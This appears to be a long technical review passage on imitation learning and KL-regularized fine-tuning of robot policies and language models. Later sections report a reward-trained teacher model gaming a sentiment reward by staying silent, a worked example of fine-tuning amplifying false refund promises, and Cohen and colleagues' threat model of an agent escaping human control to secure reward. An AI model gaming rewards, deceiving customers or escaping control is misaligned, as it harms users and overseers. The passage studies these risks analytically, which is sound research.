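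Zhang and colleagues argue that losing a mode matters when something blocks the one a policy usually uses. This is plausible, but they tested every policy with all the modes available. Under those conditions, the one-sided policies succeeded at least as often as the others on six of the seven tasks.

### How much choice do the benchmarks contain?

Zhang and colleagues' result explains how Pan and colleagues could find a single cluster of actions at the symmetry axis of Push-T even if the recordings disagreed there. Checking whether recordings agree requires examining the data. Datres and colleagues did this by taking a state from one recording, finding similar states in others, and counting the distinct groups of actions that followed. On the synthetic tasks, the method recovered the true number of routes almost exactly.

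| Recordings | Estimated modes over the next 10 actions | Over the next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Bowel grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

This supports Pan and colleagues' view that demonstrators rarely did conflicting things in nearby situations. But the figures are averages over states, which can hide a few states where demonstrators acted differently. If 7 percent of states had two modes and the rest had one, the average would be 1.07, the same as for Push-T. A single choice near the start can decide a whole episode, and Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the choices may be concentrated at such points. The bowel recordings contain two ways of grasping by design, yet their estimate over 10 actions is only 1.47.

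Regression can work even when a task allows a choice. In BlockPush, the robot can push two blocks in either order. Datres and colleagues' regression policy achieved 1.99 of the 2 goals on average and used both orders almost equally often. By the end of training, their flow policy averaged 0.47 goals and used only one order. Small differences in the starting position can evidently determine which way a regression policy does the task, as Pan and colleagues found on Kitchen.

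The studies are therefore mostly compatible. Regression averages when the observation leaves a choice fully open and the middle is invalid, as with the bowel. Most standard benchmarks rarely present such a choice, so high scores on them are little evidence of how a policy would handle one. The results still conflict for sampling policies. Zhang and colleagues' diffusion policies collapsed to one side on Push-T, while Datres and colleagues' diffusion policy used both routes on Circle almost equally. Datres and colleagues' policy drew a whole path at once, which may keep the routes further apart under noise, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

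These studies examined wavering less than averaging. Zhang and colleagues classified each rollout by the mode it attempted, and Pan and colleagues measured success and the order of subtasks, so neither counted changes of plan within an episode. The surgical robot, which gives indirect evidence, predicted ten actions at a time, carried out two and then sampled again, so the flow policy had many chances to switch sides. It still succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, probably because the instrument's position soon showed which side it was heading for.

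## Does a language model trained on many writers behave like any one of them?

A language model has much more information than the surgical robot about what it has already started doing. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, so next-token training is behavioral cloning in which the situation includes the whole history. In principle, this lets the model write each text as one writer would, even though its training data came from millions of writers.

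The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for human texts $p$ and a model $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. If the model predicts every token perfectly, the right side is zero and the model matches the distribution over whole texts. Some writer could then have produced any text that the model can produce.

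### How the text reveals its writer

Suppose half of the training texts come from a novelist who writes "grey" three times in four and "gray" otherwise, and half from one with the opposite habit. Each "grey" favors the first novelist 3 to 1. After one, the probability that the first novelist is writing is 75 percent. After two in a row the odds are 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and after three they are 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. The best prediction weights each writer's habits by these probabilities:

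$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_i P(i\mid x_{<t})\,p_i(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

When the model writes, its own spellings become the clues. The first one is a coin toss. After one "grey" the model writes "grey" again with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5$ percent, after three in a row with 73 percent, and the figure approaches the first novelist's 75 percent. Over ten spellings, it splits evenly between the two in about 6 percent of texts, exactly as often as the novelists do. A model that ignored its earlier spellings would do so in 25 percent. (Sounding like a particular writer doesn't supply what that writer knew, which is why such a model still invents birthdays.)

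Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chessformer* that earlier researchers could reliably identify individual chess players from a few games. The rules of chess make most of the past irrelevant to the best next move, but a player's earlier moves may still reveal plans and weaknesses. Monroe and colleagues therefore give their model the last seven positions as well as the current one.

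### What weakens the commitment

A model of limited ability may miss the clues or make small errors that grow as its own text becomes its context. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 test of this. A perfect model's uncertainty about the next token should stay about the same as it writes more. In the test, uncertainty rose with length, even in models that predicted human text well.

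A short context has a similar effect. After five "greys" and one "gray", the odds are still 81 to 1 in favor of the first novelist. If only the final "gray" fits in the context, the odds are 3 to 1 against the first novelist, so one stray word is enough to switch which novelist the model favors.

Fine-tuning can also remove the link between one part of a conversation and the next. Suppose developers train an assistant on single questions and answers, and half of the writers gave brief answers while the other half gave long-winded ones. No example shows a second answer, so nothing in this data teaches the model to keep the style of its first. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes a broader argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character. The model fills the gaps with patterns from many texts that describe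 assistants behaving in different ways.

### Sampling reproduces the crowd, and the likeliest answer takes a vote

A model's predictions are probabilities, and a decoding rule has to turn them into text. The usual setting is the temperature $\tau$, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1, the model samples from its predicted probabilities without adjusting them. Near 0, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

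Take three experts who answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another. A model that has learned their answers perfectly gives each answer a probability equal to the share of experts who chose it. The likeliest answer is therefore the majority's, which is right with probability

$$0.6^3+3\cdot0.6^2\cdot0.4=0.648.$$

| Who answers | Right |
|---|---|
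| Any one expert | 60% |
| The model at temperature 1 | 60% |
| The model at temperature 0.5 | 61.9% |
| The model's likeliest answer | 64.8% |

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that if every expert is equally likely to answer each question, a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot beat the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. Lowering the temperature enough lets the model beat the best expert if and only if its most likely answers score higher on average than the best expert's.

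A majority vote is not always more accurate than the individual experts. If three experts are each right 60 percent of the time but always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, independently, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, which is worse than any of them. Voting works better for weak experts when their mistakes are spread across many possible wrong answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on texts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20 percent of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With greedy decoding, the model completed more than 80 percent of the facts correctly, but at temperature 1 it stayed near the experts' 20 percent.

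Sampling can also be more accurate than every expert if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's, so each averages 60 percent over both. If the lawyer writes nine tenths of the legal text, the doctor writes nine tenths of the medical text, and each writes the rest of the other's, a model that samples is right $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.3=84$ percent of the time. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, as opposed to removing scattered errors by voting.

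Majority votes on several questions can produce a set of views that no single voter holds. For example, three reviewers might each fund a project only if it is both promising and affordable.

| | Promising? | Affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second reviewer | yes | no | no |
| Third reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A model that gives the most likely answer to each question in a separate conversation will call the project promising and affordable but advise against it. If the questions were all asked in one conversation, the model's earlier answers would narrow down which reviewer it is imitating, so its advice would follow from them.

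### What chess programs show about voting

Chess is a good test of voting because ratings measure strength well. On Lichess, which supplied the games below, the average rating is about 1525, and a tenth of players are above 2000. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves without searching ahead. Each network learned from players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The developers later reported, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, that every version plays above the level of the people it imitates. They compare playing Maia 1100 to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, who "tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes".

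Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured this in online games, matching each opponent with the version of Maia closest to their rating. Maia performed at 1251 against players rated about 1100 and at 2138 against players rated about 2500, for whom the closest version was the 1900 one. Both figures are above the rating band that the version learned from.

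They also built their own imitator, Allie, and varied how it chose its moves. Against players rated about 1100, Allie performed at 1134 when it sampled its moves, close to the people it was imitating. Against players rated about 2500, it performed at 2136 when it sampled. Always playing the likeliest move, which is in effect a vote among the players it imitated, added about 124 points, but at 2260 Allie was still well short of its opponents. When it also searched through possible continuations, it reached 2528. This suggests that by calculating ahead, strong players see things that a vote over single moves can't recover.

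Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether an imitator can beat everyone in its data. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on transcripts of Lichess games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The models received only this text, without a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data, since moves in common positions varied less at higher rating cutoffs. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the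 same way.

The gain came from relatively few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. These results fit the idea that a vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

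But many blunders are shared across players. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, found that even when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. A vote preserves any mistake that most players make. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of human experts.

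Which rule is better depends on what the imitator is for. A training partner for an 1100-rated player should sample, because occasional blunders are part of playing at that level, while the vote is better for a player who wants advice. The current version, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, lets the user set the temperature. Monroe and colleagues report that its largest model predicts 57.1 percent of human moves. The 2020 versions predicted about 52 percent.

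### When the likeliest text is one that nobody would write

Choosing the most likely option at every step can produce a very unusual text. Suppose novelists introduce a line of dialogue with "said" 60 percent of the time and with some other verb otherwise, choosing independently each time. Over 100 lines, the most likely sequence is "said" 100 times. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or less than 1 in $10^{22}$, so practically no novel contains it. Real sequences typically contain about 60 uses of "said". Each of these is even less likely than the sequence of 100, but there are so many of them that a novel will usually contain one.

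The same arithmetic can make an empty output the most likely one. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 equally good translations that share 99.9 percent of the probability, while the remaining 0.1 percent goes to an empty translation. The empty translation is ten times as likely as any real one. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne took a translation model of the time and searched for its most likely translation of every sentence in an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, that was the empty translation. Translation systems normally used an approximate search, which had hidden the problem because it failed to find these empty translations.

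Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues with drawing wide attention to the generic, repetitive text that language models produced at low temperatures. The problem became less severe as models grew and fine-tuning data improved, and Pipis and colleagues found several chat models that rarely looped.

Looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Pipis and colleagues gave open models of up to 32 billion parameters problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 percent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 percent. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30 percent, although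 the larger model it was trained to imitate looped in only 4 percent.

A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as its teacher, so the difference must come from what the small model failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues prove that imperfect learning can cause loops. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact 30 percent of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from four others, training spreads the 70 percent over all five, 14 percent each. Restating the fact keeps its 30 percent, so a greedy student, which always picks the most likely step, restates it again and again. Loops were also more common on hard problems, where this confusion is more likely. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest.

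*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes how each repetition in a loop makes the next more probable, and how greedy decoding cannot escape the loop. The same inference that keeps a novelist's spelling consistent prolongs the loop, because a text that has repeated a sentence ten times will probably repeat it again. Raising the temperature largely removes the loops, and most developers recommend it. But it doesn't teach the model the correct step, and the small models still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

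### Do simulated people stay in character?

Researchers increasingly use language models to play patients, students or voters. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* that simulated patients who describe severe depression often recover after one kind remark, unlike real people. They tested three small open models in conversations of 10 to 60 turns and had another model judge whether each line fit the assigned character and whether it contradicted an earlier line. This judge agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with one another.

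In open-ended conversation, 99 percent of the lines by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with all its earlier lines, but only 62 percent fit its character. A text can therefore remain coherent even when its speaker stops fitting the character. Reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward raised the share of fitting lines by 59 percent in open-ended conversation, 21 percent for students and 38 percent for patients, relative to the original model. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that this method may also penalize justified changes of mind.

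Newer and larger models also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 without knowing the assigned character. In some conversations, the student model received a hidden message, either at fixed times or when its score had moved too far from the first rating.

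| Hidden message to the student model | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder, at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Full character description, at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Full character description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Instructions on the behaviors that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Without reminders, descriptions, or instructions, the simulated students' symptoms fell by almost three quarters. From the second rating on, short reminders slowed the decline by 22 to 27 percent, full descriptions by 35 to 38 percent, and specific instructions by 87 percent. Intervening when a student showed signs of drift was not consistently better than intervening at fixed times. The scores compare each simulated student with its own first four turns, so they don't show how much a real student's symptoms would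 vary over such a conversation. But so large a fall is hard to explain by ordinary variation.

Leins and colleagues also describe earlier findings that models can keep answering direct questions in character while their spontaneous behavior drifts. A questionnaire given in the middle of a simulation may therefore miss the drift.

The drift may come from fine-tuning, which all the models in these studies had gone through and which favors one character, the helpful assistant. If that character starts out far more probable than a struggling student, a few cheerful replies can outweigh the description in the prompt, and each one becomes further evidence for the assistant. This would make the drift consistent with the example of the two novelists, in which more text makes the writer more certain. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites research that fits this explanation,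 including a direction in a model's internal activity related to the assistant character. But the model moves away from the assistant along this direction during long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users, so a pull toward the assistant can't explain all drift. Leins and colleagues mention two other possible causes: the opening instructions may lose influence as the conversation grows, and training may reward agreeable answers.

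Fine-tuning a model on the people it will simulate can make the novelists' pattern reappear. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers in civic meetings and measured how accurately a classifier could identify the speaker early and late in each simulation. Between early and late turns, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128, in either direction, for models that were only prompted and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. In the fine-tuned models, later turns were often easier to attribute than early ones, as expected if the growing record narrows down the speaker. Fine-tuning reduced the change in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

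### Training on whole responses

Next-token training teaches a model to continue human text, but not to continue its own. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) addressed the same weakness in cloned robot policies by comparing the imitator's own episodes with the demonstrators'. Some recent methods similarly compare a language model's own text with human text.

Jelassi and colleagues have the model write several short continuations of a training text, then compare their average features with those of the real continuation. The features $\phi$ are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model. For a context $c$, a continuation $\hat y$ earns the reward

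$$r(\hat y)=2\,\phi_c(\hat y)\cdot\phi_c(y)-2\,\phi_c(\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[\phi_c(\tilde y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the real continuation and $\tilde y$ stands for the model's own continuations. The first term rewards resemblance to the real continuation. The second penalizes resemblance to whatever the model already writes often, which preserves variety.

This is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching applied separately to each context, and it has the same weakness if the features are too coarse. If length were the only feature, a model that always wrote medium-length replies could match a mixture of long and short ones. Jelassi and colleagues rely on many features to rule this out. If the features are rich enough, only the distribution of the training texts matches perfectly, so feature matching and next-token training have the same ideal result.

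A variant of the method shifts the model from matching how often people give each answer toward always giving the most common one. Suppose 70 percent of people continue a text with A and 30 percent with B, and each continuation has its own feature. Under the full reward, training settles when the model also writes A 70 percent of the time. If the designer halves the reward's second term, training settles at 90 percent, and without that term the model always writes A. The designer can thus use training to produce a preference for common answers that otherwise comes from lowering the temperature.

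For their main test on code, Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. The table gives the best results for each method.

| Training | Problems solved with greedy decoding | Next-token loss | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Next-token | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
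| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Models trained with feature matching solved about as many problems as models trained on test results, without using any tests, and predicted held-out reference solutions better than models trained on next-token prediction. The better prediction is surprising because next-token training minimizes exactly this loss. Jelassi and colleagues think that their way of rescaling the features makes the objective approximate the same loss over whole sequences. Feature mismatch was also lower than with next-token training, even on continuations much longer than the 8 tokens used in training. On raw code without questions, prediction loss and feature mismatch were nearly the same as with next-token training, but accuracy still improved. Each update is slower with feature matching, and the largest model they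 tried had 7 billion parameters. Results on code and translation also provide little evidence about whether a model would stay in character through a long conversation.

Adversarial training relies on a classifier instead, as GAIL does. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines this with an automatic check of correctness. A response earns a reward for resembling human work only if it passes the check, and the classifier trains only on model responses that pass, so it can't succeed just by detecting wrong answers. It also trains on a mixture of old and new responses, because otherwise it may stop detecting earlier differences, and the model could then cycle from one style to another. Since the classifier receives features of the finished response, it could in principle detect a change of style halfway through, which GAIL's classifier could miss because it judges single steps. But the designers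 choose those features for each task, and the classifier can't detect a change that the features don't capture.

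## Does a KL penalty keep a fine-tuned model to what demonstrators would do?

Developers rarely stop at imitation. They usually take a model that has learned to predict human text, the base model, and train it further to earn a reward, such as a rating of its answers. To keep the result close to what people write, they subtract a penalty that grows as it departs from the base model. With reward $R$, base model $\pi_0$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the fine-tuned model $\pi$ maximizes

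$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL penalty is infinite if the fine-tuned model can write a response that the base model never could. So if the base model matched human text exactly, the fine-tuned model could only write responses that some person could have written. But real base models don't match human text exactly, and fine-tuning can make a rare response common.

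### What the penalty makes optimal

The best solution multiplies each base-model probability by the exponential of reward divided by penalty strength:

$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives $R(y)=\beta\ln\frac{G(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$, and put this into the objective:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,G).$$

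Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to $G$, so the objective is highest when $\pi=G$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress this equivalence in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) described this kind of training as approximating a target distribution fixed in advance. The base model is the prior, and the reward serves as evidence.

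Suppose a base model has learned from a company's customer-service chats. No employee ever falsely told a customer that a refund was on its way, but the model is imperfect and does so 1 percent of the time. Customers like to hear it, so their ratings give this reply a reward 5 points higher than any other. At $\beta=1$, the false promise has a weight of $0.01\,e^5\approx1.48$ and everything else has a weight of 0.99, so the best policy makes the promise

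$$\frac{1.48}{1.48+0.99}\approx60\%$$

of the time. The average reward rises by 2.95, which more than pays for a penalty of 2.09. At $\beta=0.5$, the figure is 99.6 percent.

### Fixing an average instead of a reward

A designer may want to control how often something happens across many outputs. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of requiring that half of all generated biographies be of women. Among all distributions with the required averages, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. This generalizes the maximum entropy principle that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes, and the solution has a similar form:

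$$p(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)},$$

where $\phi$ holds the features and $\lambda$ their weights. To find $\lambda$, the method samples texts from the base model, weights each one by $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}$, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the weighted averages are right. It then trains a model toward $p$ by minimizing the forward KL.

Only 7.4 percent of the base model's biographies were about women. Raising that share to half requires making each biography of a woman $0.926/0.074\approx12.5$ times as likely relative to each biography of a man, so $\lambda=\ln12.5\approx2.53$. Fine-tuning with a reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman and a KL penalty of strength 1 would have the same solution, but the designer would have to know the right reward in advance.

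Under this constraint, whether any single biography is about a woman is still random. Ten biographies from a perfect solution would include exactly five of women only about a quarter of the time. The solution also keeps the base model's relative probabilities among women's biographies, so if the base model's biographies of women were mostly of singers, the new model's would be too. When every output must meet a requirement, such as mentioning sports, the solution is simpler. It discards the outputs that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

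In practice, the trained model reached about 36 percent women instead of 50. When Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four professions at once, scientists rose from 1.5 to about 20 percent against a target of 40, and athletes fell from 19.5 to 11.9 percent against a target of 10. They also compared their method with an ordinary KL penalty on the task of writing very positive text. Of 10,000 samples from the penalized model, 4,418 were copies of one text and 3,560 were copies of another.

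### Why an ideal imitator would leave an opening

In the refund example, the reward amplified an error in the base model. Cohen and colleagues argue that a better imitator would not solve this problem, because even an ideal one would leave something similar for the reward to amplify.

Imitation makes the divergence from the demonstrators to the base model small, and the KL penalty limits the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the base model. Neither limits the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the demonstrators. In the false-refund example, the divergence from the employees to the base model is $-\ln0.99\approx0.01$, and the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the base model is 2.09. The divergence from the fine-tuned model to the employees is infinite, because the fine-tuned model makes a promise the employees never made.

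An imitator that updates correctly on evidence must give some probability to acts that the recordings don't contain. For example, under a counting rule in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), an action that demonstrators took $n_a$ times in $n$ visits to a state gets probability $(n_a+1)/(n+A)$, where $A$ is the number of available actions. If there are two possible replies and demonstrators gave the honest one in all 98 recorded cases, the false one gets a probability of 1 percent. In a situation missing from the recordings, it gets 50 percent.

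Cohen and colleagues study a far more capable imitator, Solomonoff induction. This idealized predictor treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. As recordings come in, programs that predict them well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

Take any of these programs and add an instruction: after a certain event $E$, switch to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Until $E$ first happens, the altered program predicts exactly what the original does, so no recording can count against it. It has less weight only because it is longer. If the instruction adds $\Delta$ bits, the altered program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. This holds for every program, so when $E$ happens, the imitator gives any sequence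 of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$ gives it. Therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\text{imitator})\le\Delta\ln2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v)+d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward function $U$, the event $E$, or a number $v$ that encodes how much reward the policy must reach. The constant $d$ accounts for the code that joins these programs. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when using natural logarithms), however long the new policy then ran. Over a million actions, that is at most 0.00007 nats per action.

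More recordings help very little. Events that have already happened no longer count as unprecedented, but new events with short descriptions keep occurring. Step one billion, for example, is unprecedented when it arrives and very easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

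The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within a modest KL budget, but it doesn't show that training will find that policy. The result is alarming only if achieving nearly maximal reward is harmful. For that, the paper relies on earlier arguments that a capable agent could secure its reward by escaping human control. Also, no real system performs Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it.

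Replacing the KL divergence with total variation would make matters worse, because a limit of 0.05 would allow the fine-tuned model to take a catastrophic action 5 percent of the time even if the base model never took it.

### The teacher who learned to say nothing

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues had the open language model Mixtral-8x7B write a student's side of a conversation. The same model also wrote the teacher's side, but a small network trained by reinforcement learning adjusted its predictions. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over 256 tokens.

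They first tried a fixed penalty per token. Either it was so strong that the teacher learned nothing, or the reward outweighed it once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy. They therefore capped the total KL divergence for each conversation at 10 or 20 nats. They dropped one of the seven training runs, in which the teacher had received much less reward.

The teachers learned to stay silent because a silent student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty replies fit in 256 tokens. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few exchanges. Once the transcript contained some silences, the base model predicted more of them, just as it continues a novelist's spelling. With 20 nats, the teachers also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

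Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a model can do in every conversation what the base model does in about one in 22,000, since $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding to a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. They didn't count, but this seems likely to be right. When they doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token, silence was about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20.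 A low average divergence per token is therefore little assurance that a model will do what demonstrators would.

The experiment supports the claim that reward training can push a model into simple behavior that people don't show, with only a small KL divergence from the base model. It doesn't test the link between simplicity and maximal reward, since silence would be simple whatever its reward. The result may also help explain an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues. When they optimized a stand-in for the reward they wanted, the real reward first rose and then fell as the divergence from the base model grew.

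### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose penalizing departures from a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\nu(a).$$

The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help.

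| Reply to a refund request | Plausible model A | Plausible model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Refuse | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| Falsely promise a refund | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

No finite reward can now make the false promise appear, because one plausible model rules it out.

To choose the plausible set, the imitator ranks all models by their current weight. It keeps a model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true demonstrator $\mu$ has prior weight $w(\mu)$ and $\alpha<\delta\,w(\mu)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the set always contains $\mu$. The pessimistic probabilities are then never higher than the demonstrator's, so

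$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

If a policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is within a given budget, its KL divergence from the demonstrator is within the same budget. This guarantee doesn't hold for an ordinary base model.

In return, someone has to be available to answer the imitator's questions. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, summed over all time, have a finite total. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often, but the total number of questions can still be large. If the probability of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the guarantee more certain but admits more models, so there is more disagreement and the imitator asks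 more questions.

Nobody can run this imitator as defined, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could limit a system's ability.

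### When the clone is too sure of itself

If the reward is right, a KL penalty to a cloned policy has a reassuring property. The demonstrators' own policy $\pi_E$ is among the options, and its penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence that cloning makes small. The best policy must score at least as well, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

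*Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that in tasks with finitely many states, this divergence shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. If the demonstrators were nearly optimal, the bound on how much practice is needed to find a good policy shrinks at the same rate. These guarantees concern reward, so they would hold for the model that promises false refunds.

They also rely on a clone that spreads its probability over many actions in unfamiliar states, but neural networks may concentrate it on a few. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained a robot policy network to output a bell curve of actions, using recordings of a simulated hand opening a door. The curve became narrower away from the recorded paths, where it should have been widest, and narrowed further as training went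 on.

For a new policy with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a clone with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(m-m_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose the means of the fine-tuned policy and the clone differ by 0.5, and the policy's standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1. If the clone's standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is also 0.1, the KL divergence is 12.5. If $\sigma_0$ has shrunk to 0.01, the divergence is about 1,297. The gradients also grow as $\sigma_0$ shrinks, which makes training unstable, and the penalty pulls the robot toward the clone's guess where that guess is worst.

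Setting a minimum for $\sigma_0$ stops the explosion, but the penalty still pulls toward a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With this change, KL-penalized training significantly outperformed the leading methods of the time on simulated walking and hand manipulation.

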